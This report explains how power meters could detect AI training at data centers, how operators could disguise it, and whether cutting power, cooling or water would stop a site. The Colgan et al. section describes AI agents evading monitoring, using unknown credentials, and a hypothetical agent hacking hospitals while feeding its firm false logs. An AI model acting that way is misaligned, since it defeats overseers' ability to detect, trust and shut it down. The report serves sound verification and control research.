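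### Why a whole site rises and falls together

The chips in a training run exchange results at every training step, and none can start the next step until all have finished. A chip draws nearly its maximum power while it computes and much less during the exchange. *EasyRider* reports that an H100's power draw falls by 80% within milliseconds.

Swings in the chips' power use add up when they happen at the same moment and largely cancel out when they are unrelated. If 10,000 chips each swing by 500 watts in step, the site's power swings by 5 megawatts, but if they swing independently, it typically varies by only about 50 kilowatts (500 watts × √10,000).

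*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports power readings from a large training job on racks of H100s. Most of the variation in power was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. According to the paper, the largest jobs can cause power swings of hundreds of megawatts. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes the same pattern at the rack, the data center and the utility connection.

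Inference has no such common rhythm, because requests arrive at different times and the software regroups them at every step. Mughees and colleagues reported measurements showing repeated drops in power during training and irregular bursts during inference. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) likewise finds that inference does not produce similar patterns across a whole facility.

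### What grid operators have seen

Power systems have natural frequencies. A load that fluctuates at one of them can cause growing oscillations, much as well-timed pushes make a playground swing go higher. According to Choukse and colleagues, long transmission lines respond below one cycle per second, neighboring power plants between about 1 and 2.5, and turbine shafts from about 7 upward. In January 2019, a malfunctioning power plant in Florida set off oscillations in the eastern American grid that ended only when the plant went offline. The plant's output was swinging by about 200 MW, and a large training job's power draw could swing by much more.

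On May 4, 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert at its highest level about large computing loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that NERC had observed sudden drops in demand and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds". Training may not have caused all of these. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) attributes oscillations at a data center in the territory of Dominion, a Virginia utility, and at a cryptocurrency mine in Texas to complex interactions between control systems.

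The swings also damage equipment at the data centers. For *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power experts, and almost all said the physical stress was evident. Several described broken cranks in gas engines. One said that turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had cracked and that the site had added batteries to smooth its power. The Colossus account comes from a single unnamed source, and xAI's parent company did not respond to Malik.

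In the alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC asks grid companies to take seven actions. One is to record each site's electrical behavior continuously, with more detail during disturbances. Another is to collect information about the site, which may include the shares of its computing that go to training, inference and cryptocurrency mining. A verifier would want to compare the recordings with this information. Grid companies had to respond to the alert, but they face no penalty for ignoring its recommendations. NERC is also drafting binding rules, which would apply to computing loads of 20 MW or more under its current proposal. As of July, it planned to submit the first standard to its board in December 2026.

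Mughees and colleagues note that when several data centers share a connection point, grid operators can measure the combined swing in power but generally can't tell which site contributes most to it. A verifier would therefore need a meter for each site.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter. They used a model of training that Ko and Zhu (2025) developed to study oscillations in the grid. Each training run cycles between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. The chips compute for 55–80% of each cycle and draw about 30% less power for the rest. One large run takes 90% of the site's AI power, with four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background. In the comparison case, inference replaces only the large run.

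The rhythm of real training is not perfectly regular. One slow chip holds up all the others, so an overheated processor or a congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore allow for drift in the rhythm.

A simple test for a fixed frequency often misses runs whose rhythm drifts. The better of the two such tests they tried divides the spectrum into steps of about 0.02 cycles per second and looks for one frequency that stands out over the whole recording. If the rhythm moves from 0.9 to 1.0 cycles per second, its power spreads over five steps and the peak falls closer to the background level. The test detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm typically drifted by 0.1 cycles per second and 23% when it typically drifted by 0.4.

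The detector they propose instead, a Viterbi tracker, comes from passive sonar and searches for gravitational waves. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds. For each slice, it measures the power at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, then looks for the best path through the slices:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\,\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j(k_j) - \sum_{j=2}^{N} |k_j - k_{j-1}|\right]$$

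*N* is the number of slices and *k*<sub>j</sub> is the path's frequency in slice *j*. *L*<sub>j</sub> is the natural logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the median power in the slice. A rhythm 20 times as strong as the median therefore adds about 3 points per slice to the path's score. The score drops by one point for each frequency step the path moves between slices, so the path can follow this rhythm one step up or down and still gain about 2 points. Random peaks in inference power jump around too much for any path to follow them without large deductions. There are about 10<sup>49</sup> possible paths, but the computer only has to keep the best one ending at each frequency as it moves from slice to slice.

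A score above about 0.91 counts as training. That threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. The tracker detected every undisguised run when the drift was 0.4 cycles per second or less, and 96% of them at the most extreme drift tested.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it averages over one second, each reading covers about one full cycle, with its high and low phases, so successive readings look the same. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averaging, and to 33% when the meter took only one reading a second. A utility's hourly billing readings are too infrequent, but two readings a second is far fewer than the millions of samples a second that researchers have taken with chip-level probes. Two were enough partly because the simulated meter had no filter against fast signals. With a sharp filter, it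 would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of rhythms.

### The price of hiding the rhythm

Kimpson, Baker and Graham also simulated an operator who knows exactly how the detector works but cannot tamper with the meter. They tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total, and the tracker caught at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of them. Adding random idle time between iterations hid at most 24% of windows, and training at that setting took about 2.6 times as long.

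The only disguise that often worked was to vary how much work the chips do in each iteration. In the first round of tests, its most extreme setting hid 55% of windows. A second version, devised later, hid 73%. Neither slows the chips down, but the model learns less from the same amount of computing, because some updates use far more data than they need. A standard approximation is

$$\text{progress per update} \propto \frac{B}{B + B_{\text{noise}}}$$

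where *B* is the amount of data behind an update and *B*<sub>noise</sub> measures how noisy the data are. Kimpson, Baker and Graham trained a small language model on one A100 chip, with 8 units of data in a normal update and a *B*<sub>noise</sub> of about 14. By this formula, an update with 64 units uses eight times as much data but makes only about 2.3 times as much progress.

In these tests, the first version needed 267% more computing than normal training to reach the same result, and the second needed 93% more. At 93% more, a 100-day training run would take 193 days or need nearly twice as many chips. Adjusting the training settings to suit the second version reduced its extra computing to 81%.

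The model had only 30 million parameters, so these overheads may not apply to a leading model. The formula implies a lower overhead for a run whose normal updates are small relative to *B*<sub>noise</sub>. For the first version, it gives 53% to 184% over the range of noise the researchers considered. The formula underestimated the overhead in the one case they could check, where it predicted 163% and the measured overhead was 267%.

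### From weak windows to a verdict

A single five-minute window is not enough evidence for an accusation, because at a 1% false-alarm rate an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. But a large training run lasts for weeks or months, so the verifier can combine evidence from many windows.

The tracker's score for each window first becomes a *p*-value, roughly the share of 5,000 comparison windows without a large training run that scored at least as high. The *p*-value then becomes a multiplier:

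$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

A window that scores higher than 99% of the comparison windows has a *p*-value of 0.01 and a multiplier of 5. An unremarkable window has a multiplier below 1. The verifier starts at 1, multiplies by each new window's multiplier and raises the alarm when the product passes 1,000.

This works like a series of fair bets. At an honest site, the multipliers average 1, so a gambler who started with one dollar would have at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000 dollars. The verifier can therefore watch indefinitely while keeping the chance of a false alarm at or below one in 1,000. An undisguised run could set off the alarm in ten minutes, since two windows that outscore all 5,000 comparisons have multipliers of about 35 each. A disguised run takes longer, but the total keeps growing if its windows look even slightly suspicious on average.

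| Time watched | Runs caught, first version of the disguise | Runs caught, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

The table covers 200 simulated runs of each version. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms.

Most of the 13% of runs that escaped detection would probably have stayed hidden however long the verifier watched, because their multipliers did not grow on average. The second version of the disguise was hardest to detect when its rhythm was between about 0.9 and 1.3 cycles per second. The simulation chose each run's rhythm at random from a range 2.5 times as wide. If all the escapes came from this harder band, an operator who deliberately stayed within it would escape about a third of the time.

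The one-in-1,000 guarantee also depends on false alarms in different windows being unrelated. At a real site, a pump or a regularly repeated job might produce a rhythm for weeks, causing the same false alarm in each window. To set the thresholds, a verifier would need recordings from the site itself, made when it was certainly not being used for training.

### Other rhythms, and training without one

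All these results come from simulated data. Published measurements support the model of training, but Ko and Zhu could not check it in detail because companies keep facility-wide power readings private. The model of inference has weaker support. Kimpson, Baker and Graham built it from descriptions of how the software schedules requests and have not compared it with real recordings. They made inference noisy so that the test would not be too easy, but if real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate could be much higher than 1%.

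Some permitted work also has a regular rhythm. Servers that only read prompts, or that process a large batch of documents overnight, may repeat the same steps together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated five loads that were not training, including inference requests that arrived in regular bursts and a program that performed every training step but discarded the updates. Three classifiers, two of which used the tracker's score among other measurements, labeled each of these loads as training at least 97% of the time. The A100's own power management also produces a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second when the chip's load varies. A verifier could list the known harmless rhythms at each site, but an operator who learned what was on the list could train at one of those frequencies.

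An alarm also does not show how large a training run is. If an agreement permits small runs, the verifier has to decide whether a rhythm in the power draw comes from a permitted run or a forbidden large one. The site's total energy use helps little, because it puts only a loose bound on the amount of computing done, as Kimpson and colleagues found on the A100.

Training that isn't synchronized could go undetected at the power meter. Methods that let sites exchange results only every few hundred iterations don't remove the rhythm in power draw on their own, because the chips within each site normally still work in step. But an operator could divide one site's chips into many groups that run out of step with one another, so that their power swings partly cancel. Fully asynchronous training, in which chips don't wait for one another, can make the model less accurate, but developers may improve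 it anyway to reduce power swings on the grid. Choukse and colleagues ask them to explore "less synchronous, more power-aware training algorithms".

### Smoothing for the grid's sake

NERC advises grid companies to install fast recorders at large computing sites, which could help verifiers by detecting the rhythm of training. But it also advises operators of AI training sites to smooth their power draw when the grid requires it, which would weaken or remove that rhythm. Operators have strong reasons to comply because, according to *EasyRider*, the instability that training can cause has already led to the rejection of some new data centers.

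Operators can smooth a site's power by giving the chips filler work, calculations that serve only to use electricity, while they exchange results. Choukse and colleagues built a system that does this and slows training by less than 5%. Operators can also set a minimum power level on the chip itself, a feature of Nvidia's GB200. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of rated power on their recording of real training, energy use rose by 10.5%.

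These two methods would probably weaken the signal without erasing it. The tracker detected every simulated run in which filler work raised power during the exchange. In a separate test, a filter was placed between the chips and the meter. When the filter removed half of the swing near the training rhythm, the detection rate fell by at most two percentage points. When it removed 90% or more of the swing in the middle of the frequency range, the rate fell to 45–63%.

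Batteries or capacitors can smooth the site's demand further. They charge while the chips exchange results and discharge while the chips compute, so the grid supplies nearly constant power. If a site's demand falls by 30 MW for the last 0.35 seconds of every one-second cycle, the storage has to absorb about 19.5 MW during each drop. That is only 1.9 kilowatt-hours, a small fraction of what an electric car's battery holds. The rate is harder to handle, because about 86,000 times a day the storage must take in nearly 20 MW and then release about 10 MW. Malik reports that some batteries installed for this purpose have needed replacing within months or even weeks. An operator who wanted to hide training would have to pay for the storage and any replacements, but would lose no computing speed and could truthfully say that the grid benefits.

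A verifier can still measure the swings in load if it places its meter between the batteries and the chips. A meter on the batteries would also work, because they have to charge and discharge in time with the training. Either option is easy enough if one large battery installation serves the whole site. But Choukse and colleagues recommend putting storage in every rack, and *EasyRider* describes a rack power supply that turns an 80% drop within milliseconds into a gradual change over tens of seconds. The verifier would then need a meter inside each rack and lose much of the advantage of measuring the whole site.

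Moving the meter doesn't help against filler work or a minimum power setting, because the chips themselves draw the extra power. It might help to ask why an operator that declares only inference needs smoothing, since inference doesn't cause the same power swings as training. The operator could reply that the chips came with the feature, or that it built the site to allow for permitted training later.

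## What happens when a data center loses grid power, cooling or water

If a verifier finds forbidden work at a data center, someone may have to stop it, and cutting off power or cooling seems a simple way. Most of the evidence on how well this would work comes from accidents. Since 2022, grid faults have moved gigawatts of data center load onto backup power, and cooling failures have interrupted cloud services, access to hospital records and a financial exchange. These operators wanted to protect their equipment and customers. An operator determined to keep computing might take more risks, so the accidents are better evidence of how the equipment responds than of how such an operator would behave.

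### Leaving the grid without stopping

The best-documented power event occurred in Northern Virginia on July 10, 2024. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a surge protector failed on a 230,000-volt transmission line at about 7 p.m. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, and each attempt caused another short circuit. The line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time. During these short circuits, the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

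Data centers switched to backup power to protect their computers, and stayed on it for different lengths of time depending on the design of the backup system. Systems that rely on batteries usually return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. A diesel rotary system draws on the energy of a spinning flywheel while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch the site back by hand. Some data centers also count voltage dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, they switch to backup power until someone reconnects them to the grid.

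This counting explains most of the event. About 1,260 of the 1,500 MW left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. Utility equipment had not disconnected any of it. The owners confirmed to NERC that their sites had moved to backup power. A verifier who relied on the utility's meters that evening could have mistaken the switch for a shutdown.

A much larger event followed on July 22, 2026. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that a mechanical failure took another 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia out of service at 7:56 a.m., and data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup generation. With less power flowing through the grid, its voltage rose, which caused a second group of data centers drawing 1,099 MW to switch as well. Demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%. It was PJM's largest event of this kind. In a similar event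 in February 2025, about 1,500 MW had left the grid.

In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an engineer who works on data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes that during such a switch the batteries take over, the generators start and the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". He is describing how the equipment should work and doesn't report a survey of the sites involved. PJM and NERC measured the load on the grid, so their figures don't show how many computers kept running.

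In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) consider what the US government could do about an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They list disconnecting a site from the grid last of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. They warn that it might not even work, citing two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running without the grid. The July 2024 and July 2026 events in Virginia both fit that description.

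However, the grid was still available during both events, and staff could reconnect whenever they chose. The events are good evidence that backup systems can take over thousands of megawatts almost instantly, and the 2024 event is good evidence that they can carry more than a thousand megawatts for hours, but neither event shows that the sites could have lasted for days.

### Emergency orders to use backup power

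The US government has started to treat data centers' backup power as a reserve for the grid. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) took effect late on July 3, during a heat wave, and ran until July 7. It allowed PJM, the grid operator, to direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators, but only during load shedding (deliberately disconnecting customers) or as a last resort before it. A data center that generates 100 MW for its own use frees that much grid power for homes and other businesses.

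PJM had nearly needed this measure on the evening of July 2, under an earlier order. In October, the Department of Energy issued another order because many power plants and transmission lines were due to be out of service for maintenance. The department's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) describes that order, which covered October 13 to 16, and estimates that more than 35 gigawatts of backup generation, not all of it at data centers, remained unused nationwide.

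These orders assume that a data center can keep working without grid power, since they require generators to run but don't require computers to stop. Permission to use backup power doesn't show that it works, however, and PJM did not use it on July 2. The July order required PJM to send the department, within a day, a list of every backup source it had called on. A verifier could use such a list to learn which sites had run without the grid.

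The orders also show why cutting off grid power may not stop AI. Preparing a data center to run without the grid during a heat wave also prepares it to keep running if a government disconnects it.

### How long the fuel lasts

Once the generators have started, the limit is fuel. A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 liters for each kilowatt-hour it produces, so a 100 MW load needs

$$100{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 0.27\ \text{liters/kWh} = 27{,}000\ \text{liters per hour}$$

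Two days at that rate would take about 1.3 million liters. A road tanker holds around 30,000 liters, so the site would need a delivery about every 67 minutes to keep running once its tanks were empty. A site drawing 1,240 MW, like New Carlisle at full load, would need about 11 tankers an hour. An operator could hardly keep up those deliveries for weeks, and people would notice them.

The operator can make the fuel last longer by turning off most of the computers. At a PUE of 1.2, a group of 128 H100s, enough to serve a large model efficiently, would use about 55 liters of diesel an hour. The 1.3 million liters that would last two days at full load could run this group for more than two and a half years, although diesel doesn't keep that long without treatment. Waiting for the fuel to run out would therefore end a large training run within days but might leave a dangerous model running for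 much longer.

A site that gets all its electricity from its own gas turbines can run without the grid or diesel for as long as the pipeline supplies gas. But many of the largest AI sites have much less backup power than they would need at full load. Losing the grid would immediately stop most of the training at these sites, and the operator would lose the work done since the last saved copy of the model. Their limited backup power might still keep storage, networks and some of the chips running.

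### When the backup system fails

Backup power doesn't always work. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) describes an outage at a data center in the Netherlands on July 15, 2026, that began with a three-millisecond voltage drop. Breakers disconnected both of the site's utility feeds. One of its two diesel rotary systems took over without interruption, but electrical components in the other failed. Two of the three affected rows of computers switched to the working system. The third lost power when an overload tripped a breaker.

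The cooling system caused more trouble. The disturbance knocked out a controller, which failed to restart the pumps that circulate chilled water. The chillers still had electricity, but they shut down because no water was flowing. Construction work had put the redundant cooling system out of service.

Storage equipment began shutting itself down about an hour after the fault. The hall reached 44 °C after two hours, above the machines' safe limit, and after three and a half hours engineers had turned off everything they could still reach. Cooling returned about 70 minutes later, but restoring all the services took until the next morning. Customers had disruptions for nearly 15 hours in total.

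This incident shows how much a site's response can depend on details that an outsider would not know, such as one controller and a construction project, but a single incident can't establish how often backup systems fail. A government planning to stop a site by cutting its grid connection could not count on the backup power failing, because the other backup system at this site worked perfectly.

### How fast a data center heats up

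A data center without cooling heats up because the computers continue to turn electricity into heat. If the pumps are still circulating water but the chillers have stopped, the water in the pipes and tanks absorbs the heat for a while. Suppose 10 cubic meters of water, which weigh 10,000 kilograms, serve equipment that produces 1 MW of heat. The time for the water to warm by 20 °C is

$$\frac{10{,}000\ \text{kg} \times 4{,}186\ \text{J/(kg·°C)} \times 20\ \text{°C}}{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{J/s}} \approx 840\ \text{seconds} = 14\ \text{minutes}$$

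A 100 MW site would need 1,000 cubic meters of water for the same 14 minutes. Some operators install large tanks of cold water to get more time.

If the pumps stop too, most of that water no longer reaches the chips. A 100-kilowatt rack holding 50 liters of coolant would warm it by 20 °C in about 42 seconds. The volume is only an example, but racks this powerful would clearly overheat quickly. Conventional racks draw around a tenth as much power, and the walls, floor and metal around them can absorb a larger share of their heat. Older data centers may therefore take hours to overheat, while a hall full of AI chips could overheat within minutes.

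Chips have temperature sensors and protect themselves in two stages. First, a chip that gets too hot lowers its clock speed and usually its voltage, which engineers call thermal throttling. The power that goes into switching transistors is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. A chip that reduced its clock speed to 70% and its voltage to 80% would therefore cut this power to

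$$0.7 \times 0.8^2 \approx 45\%$$

of its previous level while keeping 70% of its speed. If the temperature still rises past a second limit, the chip or its server shuts down. Storage devices and network switches have limits of their own, and a large training run may halt when any essential part of the system fails.

Cutting off part of a data center's cooling is much less effective at halting AI than cutting off all of it. A site that loses half its cooling can slow its chips so they produce less heat, and it might still run at well over half its normal speed. Slowing the chips can't keep a site running once it has lost all its cooling, because even slow chips produce heat that the site can no longer remove.

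### The London heat wave and the Chicago exchange

Cooling systems at several data centers failed on July 19, 2022, when the temperature in London passed 40 °C for the first time. At Google's site, several redundant cooling systems failed together. According to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2022), engineers received an alert at 2:33 p.m. local time. About an hour and a half later, they began stopping low-priority work across the region, partly to reduce the heat. Computers in the affected data center kept running until three and a half hours after the alert, when engineers turned it off to prevent damage and a longer outage.

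Repairing the cooling took another four hours, and restoring most services took 14 hours after that. A few customers waited until the following day. Oracle also turned off some of its London equipment on the day the cooling failed "to prevent uncontrolled hardware failures", according to a notice quoted in Tech Newsday's *Google And Oracle Data Cloud Shut Down As U.K. Battles Heatwave*.

An operator with limited cooling or backup power can choose which computers to keep running, as Google did when it stopped low-priority work first. During an AI shutdown, an operator that wanted to continue a forbidden training run might turn off its ordinary customers' work before its own.

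The same heat wave disabled both data centers of a London hospital trust, and the effects lasted much longer than those of Google's outage. According to the review by Guy's and St Thomas' (2023), the first high-temperature alert at Guy's Hospital came at 11:29 a.m., when the data center reached 26 °C. The air conditioning failed at about 12:50 p.m. Staff started shutting down some of the equipment at 1:34 p.m., but the temperature reached 50.3 °C at 2:16 p.m.

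The data center at St Thomas' Hospital had reached 36.2 °C by then, below the manufacturer's limit of 40 °C, but its storage disks were failing. The review concluded that the age of the equipment, low humidity and heat had probably together caused the damage. Temperatures at both sites were normal again by 5:20 p.m., but the trust needed several weeks to restore most of its systems, partly because they were old and interconnected and only a few people understood them well.

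In November 2025, a cooling failure halted trading on CME, one of the world's largest exchanges for futures and other derivatives. CME's computers are in a CyrusOne data center near Chicago. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) explains that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The cooling system became overloaded, although the site never lost power. CME said that the first attempts to fix the cooling made matters worse and led several chillers to fail.

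The cooling failure at CyrusOne's data center near Chicago developed slowly. CyrusOne first told clients about the problem at 4:19 a.m. Central time on November 27, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME announced the trading halt at 8:41 p.m., more than 16 hours later. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that the temperature inside had passed 38 °C despite the cold weather. Heat built up because the equipment that should have carried it outdoors was not working properly.

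CyrusOne restarted some chillers at reduced capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment. Trading stopped for about ten hours. CME had a backup site near New York but chose not to switch to it because early information suggested the outage would be short.

These cases suggest that cutting off cooling is an unreliable way to stop a site quickly. Computers at all of these sites ran for hours after the first sign of trouble, and CyrusOne's ran for most of a day. Modern AI halls would probably overheat much faster if cooling failed completely, but none of these incidents involved a complete cooling failure in such a hall.

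### Losing the water supply

None of these incidents began with a site losing its water supply, so the case for using water to stop a data center rests on engineering calculations. An operator that relies on evaporative towers would first use any stored water. Removing 100 MW of heat by evaporation takes about 3,500 cubic meters of water a day, plus about 1,200 to flush out minerals. A tank the size of an Olympic swimming pool, which holds around 2,500 cubic meters, would therefore last about 13 hours, or about 17 if the operator temporarily stopped flushing the towers.

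Trucking in water would be harder than trucking in diesel. Replacing 3,500 cubic meters of water a day would take around 117 daily deliveries by 30-cubic-meter tankers, compared with about 22 for the diesel that a 100 MW load needs. A private well or a nearby river could make deliveries unnecessary.

Many sites that lose their water supply could switch to another form of cooling, such as outside air in cool weather or air-cooled chillers. A site that evaporates water only on the hottest days would be unaffected by a loss in winter, and a fully dry-cooled site would be barely affected at any time of year.

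A water cutoff would work best during a heat wave at a site with evaporative towers, little water storage and no alternative cooling. Once the stored water ran out, the water in the cooling loops would start to warm. As in any other cooling failure, the operator would then have to reduce the load to match the remaining cooling, turn the computers off or risk damaging them.

Cutting off water can also create dangers unrelated to computing. If the same pipe feeds the fire sprinklers, closing it leaves the building without working sprinklers while its electrical equipment may be overheating. If the pipe also serves the neighborhood, other people lose their water too.

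### Comparing the three

When a chip loses power, it stops computing and producing heat. If cooling or water fails but the power stays on, the chip keeps computing and getting hotter until it shuts itself down, someone turns it off or it breaks.

| What the site loses | Time until computing stops | What could keep it running | Risk to equipment | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection only | Seconds to minutes without generators, hours or days with them | Generators or an on-site power plant | Usually low | A sudden change in load can disturb the grid |
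| All sources of power | Immediately | Nothing at that site | Low after an orderly shutdown, higher after a sudden cut | Everyone who relies on the same circuits loses service |
| Cooling | Probably minutes in a dense AI hall, hours in the recorded incidents | Partial cooling, slower chips or temporary equipment | High if the computers stay on | Everyone who relies on the same hall may lose service |
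| Water | Hours or days, or never | Stored water, wells or dry cooling | Low at first, then the same as for cooling | Possible loss of fire protection or of the neighbors' water |

Cutting every source of power is the only one of these that is both fast and certain. It takes more preparation than cutting the grid connection, because someone has to know about every battery, generator and cable and be able to disconnect them. This is easiest with the operator's help. If the operator refuses, the authorities need access to the site, and how soon the computers stop depends mainly on how quickly people can legally get inside.

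An orderly shutdown also limits the damage. After Google turned off its overheating data center in London, most services were back within 18.5 hours. The hospital trust, whose disks failed in the heat, spent weeks on recovery and £1.4 million on extra technology. The comparison is imperfect because Google had newer systems and many more engineers, but it is still a good reason to turn off the computers while the cooling works and to stop the pumps only after the equipment has cooled.

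### Harm to hospitals and other users

The hospital trust's experience is also a warning about shared data centers. The failure affected 371 IT systems, and doctors could not open patients' electronic records or order tests and prescriptions in the usual way, so staff went back to paper. During the two weeks when the main patient systems were down, diagnostic tests fell to 68% of their usual number and admissions for planned surgery fell to 71%. Other hospitals took some of the trust's heart surgery and transplant patients. By January 2023, the trust's review had found one case of moderate harm to a patient and none of serious harm.

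The hospitals in that case owned the computers. But a hospital that keeps its records at a commercial cloud site could lose them in the same way if a government shut down the site because of an AI system on another floor. In an example by Colgan and colleagues, an out-of-control AI runs on rented computers in a building shared with other companies.

A second site doesn't always protect users. The hospital trust's two data centers were meant to back each other up, but the same heat wave disabled both. In Google's 2022 outage, engineers accidentally redirected internal traffic away from all three of the region's zones instead of only the overheated one, which made some data unavailable even to customers whose services should have survived. CME had a backup site and didn't use it. A planned shutdown could avoid some of these problems by giving essential users time to move, but in an emergency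 the AI system could keep running during that time.

The Energy Department's July order exempted backup power that serves critical needs, including at hospitals, emergency call centers and water treatment plants. Because it listed types of facilities and not the software they depend on, it is unclear whether the exemption would cover a commercial data center that stores a hospital's records. An AI shutdown order would need a list of the critical services that rely on each data center, made before the emergency, because the people cutting the power would have no time to compile one. Separate circuits for AI equipment would help more, since staff could then disconnect the AI chips and leave the hospital's servers on.

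Stopping many sites at once could also affect people who don't use them. The grid has to match supply and demand continuously, and a data center removes the same demand from it by switching to generators as by turning off its computers. After the 3,800 MW drop in July 2026, PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its permitted limit in nine minutes, with no significant effect on reliability. A nationwide halt could remove much more demand. The first data centers to disconnect that July morning raised the voltage enough to make a second group disconnect, so grid operators would probably want to disconnect sites in stages. They would also need to reconnect them gradually, because NERC warns that large loads returning without coordination could cause new problems.

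## Who can order the power cut in the United States

Stopping a data center by cutting its power requires legal authority as well as access to the switches. In a study released by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab in October 2026, Colgan and colleagues concluded that if the government decided tomorrow that an AI system had escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the system's electricity fast enough. The study covers loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. It excludes misuse by a person and ordinary breakdowns, because those have an owner whom the authorities can order to act.

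### Six steps from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in steps, with the power cut last. In the table, "developer" means the company that made the model, and "deployer" means the company that runs it.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the problem | Developer or deployer | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
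| 2 | Disconnect it from networks voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts or passwords that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and data center landlords | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
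| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The first two steps already show signs of trouble. Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring, and that some have obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents worked together to compromise Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures could make the early steps much faster, but only on computers OpenAI controls.

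A power cut becomes relevant when the earlier steps fail. The developer might be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to. The AI might have turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it. Or people might not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that these four failures are not independent, because a capable AI system could cause all of them by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, all four would happen together only once in 10,000 cases.

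### When a power cut would help

In a civilizational emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, so Colgan and colleagues consider a less extreme case, in which a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware the authorities can identify.

In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model and adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the agent in a colocation data center, where a landlord rents out space and power to many companies. The license gives the original developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials through the firm's verified billing account and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it false logs.

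In this case, the first three steps have failed, but the landlord could still disconnect the right racks. A grid cut would be much less precise. If the agent used 128 H100 chips, which draw about 170 kW, in a building that draws 30 MW, it would account for less than 0.6% of the electricity the utility had to cut off.

Colgan and colleagues identify five problems that could undermine an order to cut the power, including difficulty finding the agent's hardware, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. The hardware may be harder to find than a training site because inference needs far fewer chips. Backup power has already kept data centers running through grid faults, and officials may not know what backup power a particular site has. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* reports that a NERC working group found some data centers were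 not sharing adequate information about their shifts to backup power.

### Emergency powers over the grid

In the United States, states regulate retail electricity rates and approve infrastructure, while federal regulators oversee wholesale rates and connections to the transmission system (Wiseman and McHale, 2026). Utilities are obliged to serve their customers, but they can normally disconnect a customer for reasons such as unpaid bills, meter tampering or dangerous wiring. Running a dangerous computer program is not a standard reason, so a utility that disconnected a data center for it could face a lawsuit.

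The main federal emergency power is Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. In wartime or an electricity emergency, it lets the Secretary of Energy order facilities to connect temporarily and to generate, deliver or transmit power. Congress wrote it for shortages, and the government has used it mainly to keep power flowing. E&E News' *DOE plays out worst-case scenarios for US grid* describes emergency declarations that order aging coal and gas plants to halt their retirement plans.

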